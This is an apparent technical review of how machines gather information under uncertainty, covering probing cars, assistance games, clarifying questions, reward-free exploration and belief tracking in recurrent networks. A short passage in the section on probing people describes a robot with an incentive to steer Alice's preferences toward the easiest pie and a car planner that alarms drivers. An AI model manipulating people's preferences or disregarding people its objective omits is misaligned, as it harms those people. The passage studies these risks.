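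In three scenarios, the simulated car edged into the driver's lane, braked in front of the driver, and crept into an intersection. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres individually. A passive car, used for comparison, only avoided collisions and updated its belief about the driver from whatever it observed. The probing car's belief was more accurate in every scenario, and the passive car sometimes misclassified the driver.

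Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. The probing car again had the more accurate belief in both conditions. When it found that a driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed away from the intersection.

The test statistics are very large for a study of eight people, probably because the analysis treated many moments of each drive as separate observations. So the study is good evidence that the method can work on real drivers, but weak evidence of how well it would work on most of them. It also measured how accurate the car's belief was, but not whether the car drove better as a result.

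### Probing without a bonus

The value of the test depends on what the car will do with the result. Suppose changing lanes is worth 1 if the driver is attentive and −3 if the driver is distracted. Without a test, the expected value of changing lanes is −1, so the car should stay in its lane. If the car tests the driver and the driver slows down, the expected value rises to 0.27, and the car should change lanes. The driver slows down 55 percent of the time, so the test is worth 0.15. For a car that has no reason to change lanes, the test is worth nothing, but the bonus is still 0.28 nats.

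Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, designed a planner with no bonus. Its objective contains only the costs of driving. The ideal solution is again dynamic programming over beliefs, which, as they note, probes people only to the extent that doing so improves the robot's expected performance. Since this is too hard to compute, they approximate it with a tree of possible futures:

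1. The planner samples a few ways in which the person might behave, such as preferring the left or the right lane.
2. For each one, it works out what the robot would observe after a candidate action, and what it would then believe.
3. It chooses later actions separately on each branch, using that branch's belief.
4. After a few steps, it stops branching and plans the rest without further learning.

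Probing arises from steps 2 and 3. An early action that makes the branches easier to tell apart lets later actions fit each driver better, which lowers the average cost of the whole plan. A robot that plans with a tree lacking step 2 adapts to what it observes but never acts to gather information.

Hu and Fisac compared their planner with four others, including one that used Sadigh and colleagues' bonus with a carefully tuned weight. All five used the same driving costs and the same method of inferring the driver's intentions. They ran 100 simulated trials for each setting of each planner. The planner with the bonus had a low collision rate, as Hu and Fisac's did, but its driving cost was consistently higher. The three planners that did not probe had a worse trade-off between cost and safety.

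In one trial, the robot approached the other car along the centre of the road, which revealed the driver's lane preference and left room to escape. When that preference changed after six seconds, the robot turned sharply and avoided a collision. The three planners that did not probe all crashed. The planner with the bonus learned quickly at first but missed a more efficient route on the right.

Hu and Fisac simulated the other drivers with the same game-theoretic method that the planner used to predict their behaviour, so real drivers would fit the model less well. Even with this close match, the collision rate was known only to stay below 15 percent in every setting, and 15 percent would be far too high for a real car. Planning each step took an average of 0.48 seconds with one other driver and about 4 seconds with three people, longer than the 0.2 seconds that each simulated step lasted.

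A bonus for gathering information is easier to transfer from one system to another. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Palafox, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a bonus that works with many kinds of model and many ways of updating beliefs, and uses it to learn about other agents as well as physical systems. But a designer still has to decide how much the information is worth.

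### When the machine's own objective is unknown

The designers of both cars fixed the objective in advance. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he described assistance games as a way to formalise sequential decisions with two players.

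Let θ stand for the person's preferences. The machine chooses actions to maximise the average reward over its belief about θ. Mathematically, θ plays the same role as the strength of the boat's engine, because it is a hidden part of the state. The person's actions and answers are noisy measurements of it. The person also has a reason to act in ways that reveal θ. For example, someone who wants an apple pie might leave the apples next to the baking dish so that the machine can infer this.

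The more common design is *reward learning*, in which one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on the estimate. Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie. Alice might want apple, blueberry or cherry, which all use the same crust, but she is at the office and the robot can't ask her until she comes home.

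Suppose the robot's probabilities for the three fillings are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Alice will be home in an hour. The crust takes an hour to make, and filling and baking the pie take another. The right pie is worth 10 and the wrong one 2. Each hour Alice waits at home subtracts 2 from that value, and answering a question subtracts 0.5.

| Plan | Chance of the right filling | Alice's wait | Expected value |
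|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and start now | 50% | 1 hour | 4.0 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | 100% | 2 hours | 5.5 |
| Make the crust, ask, then add the filling | 100% | 1 hour | 7.5 |

A reward learner can follow only the first two plans, because it has to finish estimating the reward before acting. The third plan relies on an answer the robot doesn't have yet. Shah points out that an assistance problem becomes equivalent to reward learning if all communication has to happen before any other action.

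Making the crust reveals nothing about Alice, so it isn't probing. But the robot can start only because it expects to learn later which filling she wants. The optimal controller in the two-step engine problem probably delayed part of its correction for the same reason.

### Questions that change the plan

Combining the two modules also affects which questions the robot asks. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn its owner's reward function. It asks when she likes to have dinner, which is reasonable, but later it asks what colour she would paint her house and where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. The robot would learn something about θ from all three answers, but the last two are unlikely to affect anything it does.

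An assistant has a reason to ask a question only if the answer could improve what it does, so a question is worth its value of information. Knowing the pie filling raises the pie's expected value from 6 to 10, so asking about it is worth 4, ignoring any loss from waiting and asking. Asking about the colour of the house is worth 0 unless the robot might have to paint it. But if four colours are equally likely, the answer would provide 1.39 nats of information, compared with 1.03 for the filling, so a robot that chose its questions by information gain alone would ask about the colour first.

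Even a question about the pie can be worthless. Suppose Alice's housemate names her favourite filling correctly with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. If he says "blueberry", the probability of blueberry rises from 0.3 to 0.36, but apple is still more likely, at 0.45. Apple also remains the best choice if he says "cherry". The robot would learn something from his answer but would use apples whatever he said, so it has no reason to ask him.

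The assistant can also postpone questions. As Shah notes, the robot could wait to ask about hiding places until it found out that aliens were about to land. It can also learn without asking. If it sees a person collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl at once, while a reward learner would have to watch the whole job and help next time.

Suppose a decorator's robot and the kitchen robot start with the same belief about Alice. The decorator's robot asks about paint and the kitchen robot asks about fillings, so they soon have different information about her. As with the two boats, their beliefs would match again if they had the same records, even though θ defines a good outcome for each robot.

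Shah stresses that the paper examines agents that are already optimal and does not explain how to build them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, has since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the assistance game, in which the person observes a hidden state and the assistant sees only the person's actions. It measures success by *assistance regret*, the difference between the total reward obtained and the total under the best joint strategy in hindsight.

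### What probing does to people

People, unlike engines, may object to being tested. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether drivers accept being probed. Answering frequent questions is also work. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for a robot that feeds people who need help with eating. The robot can ask the person how to pick up an unfamiliar food, but it first uses a model to predict the workload the question will impose.

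How a machine weighs the annoyance it causes depends on its objective. In an assistance game, the person's annoyance reduces the shared reward, so the machine should take it into account automatically. But Hu and Fisac's planner optimises only the robot's own performance. If its objective has no penalty for alarming other drivers, it will alarm them whenever the information is useful enough. Limiting information gathering to what improves performance is therefore a weak safeguard for anyone whose interests the performance measure leaves out.

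People may also change when a machine tests them. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver's style stays fixed during the encounter, but give the example of a defensive driver who becomes more aggressive after being probed. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that active probing improved on passive learning in simulated driving, but its human model also never changes. Hu and Fisac and Palafox and colleagues both allow the hidden state to drift, but the robot's actions cannot affect the drift in either model.

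Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that a car that talks to its driver influences the behaviour it observes. If a car asks a distracted driver, "Are you ready to take over?", the question may make the driver look up. A quick "yes" is then good evidence that the driver is attentive now, but poor evidence of whether they were attentive a minute ago or will be over the next minute if the car stays silent. Feng therefore wants researchers to establish the effects of such interventions and to design the interaction and the driving policy together.

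Here the influence is useful, because the car needs an attentive driver. Influence on preferences is harder to judge. If the robot gives Alice slices of apple while she waits, she may come to want an apple pie. A robot that assumes θ is fixed will conclude that she wanted apple all along. And if the robot's reward depends on how much she likes the pie when she eats it, it has an incentive to steer her towards whichever filling is easiest to make. An assistance game with a fixed θ can't represent this incentive, so we can't use it to decide whether the robot should resist it.

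The third difficulty is that probing misleads the machine when its model of the person is wrong. As Sadigh and colleagues note, an attentive but aggressive driver may speed up when another car edges over. Suppose the car's model in the made-up example predicts that attentive drivers will slow down, and this driver doesn't. After one test, the car estimates a 0.89 probability that the driver is distracted. A second test with the same result raises the estimate to 0.98, moving it further from the truth. Both tests also annoy the driver.

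Some human behaviour doesn't fit a rational model. On AXRP (2020), Shah discussed a person who would rather have two chocolates in 31 days than one in 30 days, but who may take the single chocolate when the thirtieth day arrives. A robot that asks in advance and one that asks on the day will get different answers. Without further assumptions, neither robot can tell from behaviour alone which answer reflects the person's preferences and which reflects a bias.

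People may also still be learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning which of several options is best. That person may choose an option to find out what it is like. A robot that treats every choice as a sign of preference therefore makes the same mistake as the observer in the light-dark room who read a need for information as a liking for the lamp.

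Asking questions won't help a machine if its list of possible preferences omits the true one. If Alice wants pumpkin and the robot considers only apple, blueberry and cherry, then under Bayes' rule it will divide all the probability among three wrong fillings, whatever she does. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues avoid this problem by not inferring goals. Their assistant tries to increase a person's *empowerment*, roughly the range of outcomes the person can bring about. In their example, one of four doors is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening two well-chosen doors gives as many options as opening all four. This protects against a wrong guess about the person's goal, but the assistant may do work the person doesn't need.

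### Clarifying questions from language models

Like the pie robot, a language model given an ambiguous request can either guess or ask. Developers commonly train such models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that this training discourages clarifying questions, and they propose assistance games as an alternative.

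A small calculation shows how training could have this effect. A user asks a model for a script that deletes old files, and "old" could mean created long ago or last opened long ago. The model gives the first meaning a probability of 0.6. Suppose raters give the right script 10, the wrong one 2, and a question 4, since a question doesn't provide a script. If they rate only the first reply, guessing scores 6.8 on average and asking scores 4, so training favours guessing. If they rate the whole conversation and deduct 1 for the extra turn, asking scores 9.

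When people rate replies one at a time, each reply is in effect the last action, so a clarifying question has no more value than probing had in the last push of the two-step engine problem. The problem is therefore how many future steps the training signal covers, not the use of human feedback. Shah makes a related distinction between how people train a system and what the system does, since human feedback could produce either an assistant or a reward learner.

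Planning remains hard even with ratings of longer conversations. Laidlaw and colleagues study an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so an assistant can't list them, let alone store a probability for each. They name two obstacles to larger assistance games: the decision problems are intractable, and the assistant needs an accurate model of the human user.

How often an assistant should ask also depends on how bad a mistake would be. With the scores above, a question is worth its extra turn only if the likelier reading has a probability below 0.875. If the wrong script would delete files the user needs, making it 100 points worse than the right one, the threshold would rise to 0.99. An assistant that gives the likelier reading a probability of 0.9 should guess in the first case and ask in the second.

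The number of questions a model asks is therefore a poor measure of its uncertainty. It may ask rarely because it is confident, because it gives mistakes little weight, or because its training penalised questions. An experimenter could learn more by keeping the request equally ambiguous and changing how serious a mistake would be, as in the light-dark room.

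## Learning a model for one task or for every task

The kitchen robot and the decorator's robot learned different things about Alice because they had different jobs. A robot that might have to do any job for her would need to learn about everything that could affect any of those jobs. That would take more data, but it would bring the robot closer to a goal-neutral world model, because what it knew would no longer depend on which job it had. For some simple environments, researchers have worked out how much more data this takes and which agents must have such a model.

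### The best experiment depends on the task

Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, asked what exactly an agent must learn about its environment to carry out a particular task. Their agent faces a linear system,

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

where x and u are vectors and the agent doesn't know the matrices A and B. It explores for T steps, with a limit on the average squared size of its actions. Then it has to commit to a decision, such as a control law, and only that decision counts towards its loss. Unlike Feldbaum's controller, it can therefore experiment without harming its performance.

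The agent fits A and B to its data and makes its decision by certainty equivalence. Its excess loss, compared with an agent that knows the system, is then roughly

σ² × tr(HΓ⁻¹)/T

Here σ² is the noise variance. The matrix Γ measures how strongly the experiment varied each state variable and each action, so σ²Γ⁻¹/T gives the variances of the estimates. The matrix H, which depends on the task, measures how steeply the loss rises when the agent bases its decision on slightly wrong values of A and B. The trace, tr, adds up the variances, weighting each by its effect on the loss.

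As a small example, a boat has two engines, one that pushes it forward and one that pushes it sideways. Both have a true strength of 1, which the controller doesn't know. The controller can run 100 tests. Each test runs one engine with an input of 1 and measures the result with noise of variance 1. After n tests of an engine, the variance of its estimated strength is 1/n.

The boat then has to travel 3 units forward and 1 unit sideways. If the controller misjudges the forward engine by a small amount e, the boat will miss by about 3e in that direction. The same error about the sideways engine causes a miss of about e. The expected squared miss is therefore about 9 times the variance of the forward engine's estimate plus the variance of the sideways engine's estimate, so H has the entries 9 and 1. With 75 forward tests and 25 sideways tests, this comes to 9/75 + 1/25 = 0.16.

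| Forward tests | Sideways tests | Squared miss, 3 forward and 1 sideways | Squared miss, 1 forward and 3 sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 75 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Tests are best divided in proportion to the distances, so the two trips require opposite splits. An agent that wanted the most accurate model overall would divide its tests evenly. It would need 125 tests to match the specialist's 0.16, but it could then make either trip equally well. Two specialists, one for each trip, would need 200 tests between them.

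If the trip went straight ahead, the specialist would use every test on the forward engine and learn nothing about the other. If there were ten engines and the trip used only one, an agent that divided its tests evenly would need ten times as many tests as the specialist.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that gaps like this occur in control problems too. In one example, every dimension of the system behaves alike, but the cost puts extra weight on one of them. If experiments are designed to identify the whole system, the excess loss is larger, by a factor of about the number of dimensions, than with experiments designed for the task. In another example, one dimension responds much more strongly than the rest, so most of the cost arises there. The best experiment concentrates on that dimension. An experimenter who ignored the task would concentrate on the others, because their weaker responses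 make their parameters harder to estimate. The advantage of the best experiment grows without limit as the system approaches instability.

The ideal experiment depends on A and B, which the agent is still trying to learn, so Wagenmaker and colleagues' algorithm works in stages. Each stage is twice as long as the last and uses an experiment designed from the current estimates. They prove that if the system is stable, the loss is smooth and the run is long enough, no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

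Certainty equivalence is good enough for the final decision because the variances shrink as 1/T. The formula for the last push in the two-step engine problem shows that caution would change the action by an amount of order 1/T. That would change the loss by only about 1/T², which is negligible compared with the excess loss.

Some controllers learn only what their one task requires. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests such a controller on a car that has to find its best cruising speed in unknown road conditions. The only uncertainty its objective includes is uncertainty about that speed. Suppose the score at speed v is θ₁v − θ₂v², which is highest at v = θ₁/(2θ₂). Doubling both parameters doesn't change the best speed, so the controller has no reason to find out whether they have doubled unless it also has to predict the score.

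### When random noise is good enough

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, seem to contradict all this. They study the same kind of linear system with a quadratic cost and prove that an agent can hardly do better than to add random noise to its actions. The noise is equally strong in every direction, whatever the task.

In their problem, the cost counts from the first step. The measure of performance is *regret*, the agent's total cost over T steps minus T times the average cost of the best linear controller. Their algorithm re-estimates A and B in stages that double in length, steers by certainty equivalence and adds Gaussian noise. Its regret grows as

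√(d_u² × d_x × T)

where d_u and d_x are the numbers of action variables and state variables. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth, apart from logarithmic factors.

The noise is there because steady control hides part of the system. Suppose a boat moves by x′ = ax + bu + w, where a and b are both 1 but the controller doesn't know this. With a penalty on effort of r = 1, the best push is −0.618x. A controller that always pushes this way will see

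x′ = (a − 0.618b)x + w

However long the boat sails, its controller can learn only that a − 0.618b is 0.382. A boat with a = 1.309 and b = 1.5 would produce the same data, though the best fraction of the distance to push back for that boat is 0.68. A controller with r = 10 would push back by 0.27 of the distance and learn the value of a − 0.27b instead. Each controller's objective thus determines the one combination of the parameters it can learn.

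Any departure from steady control makes the two boats distinguishable, but it also adds to the cost. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) has the simplest account of the balance. If the noise has variance σ², the squared error of the estimates after T steps is about 1/(Tσ²). The excess cost per step is proportional to this squared error, so over T steps it adds up to about 1/σ². The noise itself adds about Tσ². Leaving out constants, the regret is

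1/σ² + Tσ²

For T = 10,000, the regret is 1,010 when σ² is 0.1, 200 when it is 0.01, and 1,010 again when it is 0.001. The regret is lowest when σ² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. An earlier method reduced its noise more slowly, and its regret grew as T^(2/3).

Both results can hold because losses during learning count in only one of the two problems. Wagenmaker and colleagues' agent is judged only on its final controller, so it can explore at full strength throughout, and the controller's excess loss falls as 1/T. Simchowitz and Foster's agent has to reduce its experiments over time because the losses they cause count against it. Performing well while learning therefore leaves the agent with a worse model. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that any method with regret of order √T must end with a controller whose excess loss is at least of order 1/√T. After 10,000 steps, that is 0.01 instead of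 0.0001, again leaving out constants.

The second result, by Simchowitz and Foster, also uses "optimal" in a weaker sense. It compares how regret grows with time and with the number of variables. The upper and lower bounds differ by factors that depend on the particular system and its costs, and a targeted experiment may still reduce regret within that gap.

Exploring with simple noise also depends on the smoothness of linear systems. In a corridor where one of two actions leads forward and the other leads back to the start, an agent that acts at random takes 20 forward steps in a row about once in a million attempts. To explore such an environment, an agent has to plan how to reach places it doesn't yet know.

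### The price of being ready for any reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much exploration an agent needs to prepare for every possible goal in environments of this kind. The environment has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The agent doesn't know the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and it explores without seeing any rewards. It is then given a reward function, which may be chosen to make the task as hard as possible, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Without exploring further, the agent has to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

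Jin and colleagues proved that preparing for any reward takes at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes and that about S²AH⁵/ε² are enough. When the agent knows the reward from the start, about SAH²/ε² are enough. (These figures omit constants, logarithms and smaller terms.) With 100 states, preparing for any reward therefore takes at least about 100 times as much data as preparing for a single known reward.

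The extra factor of S comes from the number of states an action can lead to. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If the reward is known to be 1 in half of those states and 0 in the others, the agent only needs to estimate the average reward, and its estimate will typically be off by 0.005. Now suppose an adversary looks at the agent's data first and puts the rewards on exactly those states whose probabilities the agent has overestimated. Errors that would usually cancel now add up, and the total error is about 0.04, eight times as large. Reducing it to 0.005 would take more than 60 times as many trials.

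Jin and colleagues prove the lower bound with a tree that leads to many junctions of this kind. The reward function can make any junction worth visiting and assign any rewards to the states beyond it, so the agent has to learn the full set of probabilities at every junction. The number of junctions and the number of states beyond them both grow in proportion to S, so the number of probabilities to learn grows as S².

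Jin and colleagues' exploration method sets a separate goal for each state and each step of the episode. It rewards the agent for being in that state at that step and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then collects data with a random mixture of all these policies. An alternative is to spread visits as evenly as possible by maximising their entropy, but they calculate that a known algorithm for this needs an amount of data that grows as S⁵.

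Even this method doesn't learn the whole environment, because it neglects states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability. If the best policy reaches a state once in a million episodes, no reward placed there can change the expected total by much. The resulting model can therefore be inaccurate in such states and still be neutral between goals.

Later work has narrowed the gap between the bounds. For environments whose transition probabilities may change from step to step, the best algorithms now need about S²AH³/ε² episodes. Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that no algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors. Learning for a single known reward takes about SAH³/ε² episodes, which is still fewer by a factor of S. With 100 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 40 million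 episodes for a known reward and 4 billion for any reward.

Jin and colleagues left open whether the extra factor comes from not knowing the reward during exploration or from having to serve every possible reward. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) showed that it comes from having to serve every reward. In its setting, the agent sees no rewards while it explores, but later has to optimise only a limited list of them, chosen independently of its data. About SAH³/ε² episodes are then enough, the same as for a single known reward. The 100-state calculation suggests that this is because the rewards are not chosen to match the agent's errors, and the worst error over a list grows very slowly with the length of the list.

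But this guarantee applies only when ε is very small. Based on the terms Ridel and Cohen list, Li and colleagues' bound reaches the lower figure in the 100-state example only when ε is below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Ridel and Cohen's own algorithm raises this threshold to about 0.001. At ε = 0.1, the second term of its bound alone comes to about 4 billion episodes, so the guarantee for a short list of rewards is no better than the one for every reward.

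An agent could also wait for each task and explore afresh. Steier (2026) estimates in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that exploring everything once takes less data than this when there are more than about S tasks, where S is the number of states. An agent with 100 states and three tasks would therefore need less data if it learned only what each task requires, while one with thousands of unpredictable tasks would need less if it explored everything once.

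The gap between S and S² is also specific to environments without known structure. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies environments that are linear in d known features of the states and actions. There the data required grow as d² whether or not the reward is known in advance, because the hardest problems with a known reward already require that much. This result concerns worst cases, so a specialist can still need far less data on a particular system, such as the boat with ten engines.

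### What an agent can afford to forget

An agent with a narrow goal may lack a full model even if it has seen all the data, because it can discard most of the data without doing worse at its goal. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, calls a compressed record of the past adequate for a task if an agent can do as well with it as with the complete record. This holds when all the histories that look the same in the compressed record share a best action.

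The owner whose repairs cost 1 would repair the machine after any reading, so that owner needs no record of the readings. The owner whose repairs cost 70 needs to know whether a tested alarm went off. A much stricter standard, *Blackwell sufficiency*, requires that compressing the record cause no loss under any objective or prior belief.

With this kind of forgetting, the two owners would remember different things even if they had received the same readings. The difference would reflect their objectives, although forgetting doesn't put the objective into Bayes' rule.

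### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

An agent with a broad set of goals can forget less about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent is competent at enough different goals, its choices determine a model of its environment. The experimenter sets the goals and infers the model from the agent's choices, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal.

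The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see which state it is in. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its probability of achieving a goal may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

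Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can repair a faulty machine or fetch an engineer. A competent robot will try whichever is more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals something about what it expects. Their proof measures these expectations by having the agent choose between two counts.

Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and the robot can always come back for another try. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can achieve if the door opens either at most k times in ten tries or more than k times. The robot's first action must show which outcome it has chosen. When k is 2, the first outcome has a probability of 0.38, so an optimal robot chooses the second. When k is 3, the first outcome has a probability of 0.65, so the robot switches to it. From the switch at 3 out of 10, the experimenter can estimate that a push opens the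 door with probability 0.3.

With more tries, the estimate becomes finer. If the true probability of a transition is p, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. If the agent's failure rate δ is 0.9, the error is still at most 0.071 when n is 1,001. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it has some success with very long tasks. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered models whose average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent still performed well on average. Their method also worked when agents badly violated the theorem's assumption about competence.

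Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.01, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than p. The agent could meet the theorem's definition of competence without knowing that the event was possible.

The result also fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose an agent's goals are all about the next state. It will choose an action that leads to the target with probability 0.9 over one that does so with probability 0.8, and it would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Its choices depend on how the actions rank, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices place no useful limit on the probabilities.

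In the title of their paper, "contain" means only that an experimenter can reconstruct the model by giving the agent many goals and watching its first actions. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores the model in one place, separate from its goals, or that a decoder could read it from the agent's internal activity. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent learned or how it updates its estimates, so it would apply to any sufficiently competent agent, even one whose estimates depended on its costs, as those of Rantzer's minimax controller do.

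### Agents that act at random or can't see the state

The theorem assumes that agents always choose the same action in the same situation and that they see the full state. Both assumptions are unrealistic for many agents, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes them.

For agents that choose at random, Cifuentes requires a failure rate below one half. Some limit is necessary because an agent could toss a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k", then pursue that option as well as possible. Since one or the other must happen, it would succeed half the time. The best agent can succeed at most twice as often, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is at most one half, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. An agent below that limit has to favour the likelier option whenever the difference is large enough,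 and an experimenter can find the switching point by repeating the question.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals at which the agent has to be competent. The original definition covers all goals up to a given depth, and their number grows doubly exponentially with the depth. In a version that uses only choices between two sequences, the number is still enormous but grows only singly exponentially. This version's error shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

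In the extension to hidden states, Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the environment's true states and the agent's actions, even when the agent can see only observations. For the machine's owner, "have a sound machine" would be such a goal, but "hear no alarm" would not. The extension therefore requires that the experimenter can name the hidden state in the goal, and that the agent is competent at goals it may be unable to check.

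An agent whose goals concerned only its observations could use a less detailed model. Suppose two kinds of fault always set off the same alarms and respond the same way to every action. An agent that wanted only to avoid alarms would have no reason to distinguish them, and nobody could learn how often each fault occurs by experimenting on the agent's choices. Its model could be complete for every goal about alarms and still omit a difference that mattered to someone else.

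### Broad goals and narrow ones

Together, these results explain why broad competence pushes an agent towards a goal-neutral model. Suppose two agents have learned in the same environment for different purposes, but both have a failure rate of at most 0.1 on goals of depth 1,001. If a transition has a probability of 0.5, the estimate recovered from each agent can be wrong by at most 0.024, so the two estimates can differ by at most 0.047. The agents' original purposes can therefore have little effect on their models, though they can have more where transitions are rare or the agents can manage only short tasks.

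An agent with a narrow goal can succeed without a complete model. A boat that only travels straight ahead can be competent without knowing anything about its sideways engine. It might still have an accurate model, because its designer supplied one or because rough water forced it to use both engines, but its success on that one route would not be evidence that it does.

The number of tasks matters less than how much their requirements differ. A thousand trips straight ahead, all of different lengths, never depend on the sideways engine, while just one trip forward and one sideways depend on both engines. The theorems therefore don't determine how much of the world an agent trained on a single reward will model, and researchers have to examine the trained agent to find out.

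## What recurrent networks keep track of when trained on reward

A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one item at a time, each time updating a list of numbers called its *hidden state*. The hidden state is the network's only record of the past, so a network that acts well under uncertainty has to store something like a belief there. In small environments, researchers can calculate the correct belief with Bayes' rule and compare it with the hidden state of a network that learned from rewards alone.

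An objective can shape what such a network tracks by three routes:

- through the data, because the objective influences the network's actions, which affect what it observes;
- through the training signal, because training corrects only errors that change the network's score, so nothing makes it track a fact that never affects its rewards;
- through limited capacity, because a network without room for everything has to drop something, and dropping irrelevant facts loses the least reward.

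Only the first route affects a Bayesian controller, as in the example of the two boats with the unknown engine. The other two can give networks different estimates even from the same record.

### Matching hidden states to correct beliefs

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on many versions of the same kind of problem, such as the two-armed bandit, in which a network divides 20 pulls between two slot machines. Each machine pays out with an unknown probability, which changes from one episode to the next. Training adjusted the network's weights to raise its reward across many episodes. The weights then stayed fixed, so anything the network learned about a new pair of machines had to be stored in its hidden state. An optimal player needs to remember only four numbers, the counts of successes and failures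 on each machine.

On four bandit tasks and ten prediction tasks, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like optimal agents. To find out whether they also worked the same way inside, Mikulik and colleagues tested whether each could simulate the other:

1. They gave the network and the optimal player the same record of pulls and payouts.
2. They trained a small translator network to turn the first network's hidden states into the optimal player's states.
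3. They measured how far the translated states were from the real ones.
4. They let the optimal player choose actions from the translated states and measured how much its reward changed.
5. They repeated the test in the other direction, translating optimal states into hidden states.

Translating the networks' states into the optimal players' states worked well on both measures. In the other direction, the translated states often led to noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but a network may have a different hidden state for each, and no translator can turn one set of counts into two hidden states.

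In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks did well at step 3 of the test. Their random connections probably give every history its own hidden state, and a flexible translator can work out the belief from that. The same can happen with decoders, which are small models trained to read a quantity off a network's activations. A decoder's success therefore doesn't show that training taught the network to calculate the belief, or that the network uses it.

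These bandit tasks show that training on reward alone can produce nearly Bayesian updating when the task requires the full belief. They can't be used to test whether reward makes a network neglect irrelevant facts, because everything in the optimal player's state matters to its reward.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) used the same test to compare two training signals. One kind of network learned everything from reward. In the other, the recurrent part learned only to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate part learned from reward how to act.

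Both kinds of network came close to the optimal reward on the bandits, but the states of the predictive networks matched the correct beliefs more closely. Because both acted almost optimally, they probably collected similar data by the end of training, which suggests that the difference came from the training signal. Training the recurrent part on reward as well brought no further improvement.

In a harder task, the difference also affected behaviour. One of ten slot machines pays 5 and the rest pay 1. An eleventh pays at most 1, but its payout identifies the machine that pays 5. A payout of 0.3, for example, means machine 3. Pulling the eleventh machine is therefore a form of probing. The predictive networks learned the optimal strategy. The networks trained only on reward learned to pull the eleventh machine first, but they didn't use the information consistently.

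### Variables that matter and variables that don't

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) gave their networks something irrelevant to track. They trained the networks with *Q-learning*, which teaches a network to estimate the total future reward after each possible action, assuming later actions are chosen well.

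In Lambrechts and colleagues' T-maze, an agent sees at the start whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a corridor. It has to remember this for 50 steps and then turn toward the treasure. In a second task, Mountain Hike, the agent tries to reach a summit using only noisy readings of its altitude. The correct belief in this task has no simple formula, so they approximated it with a large sample of possible positions.

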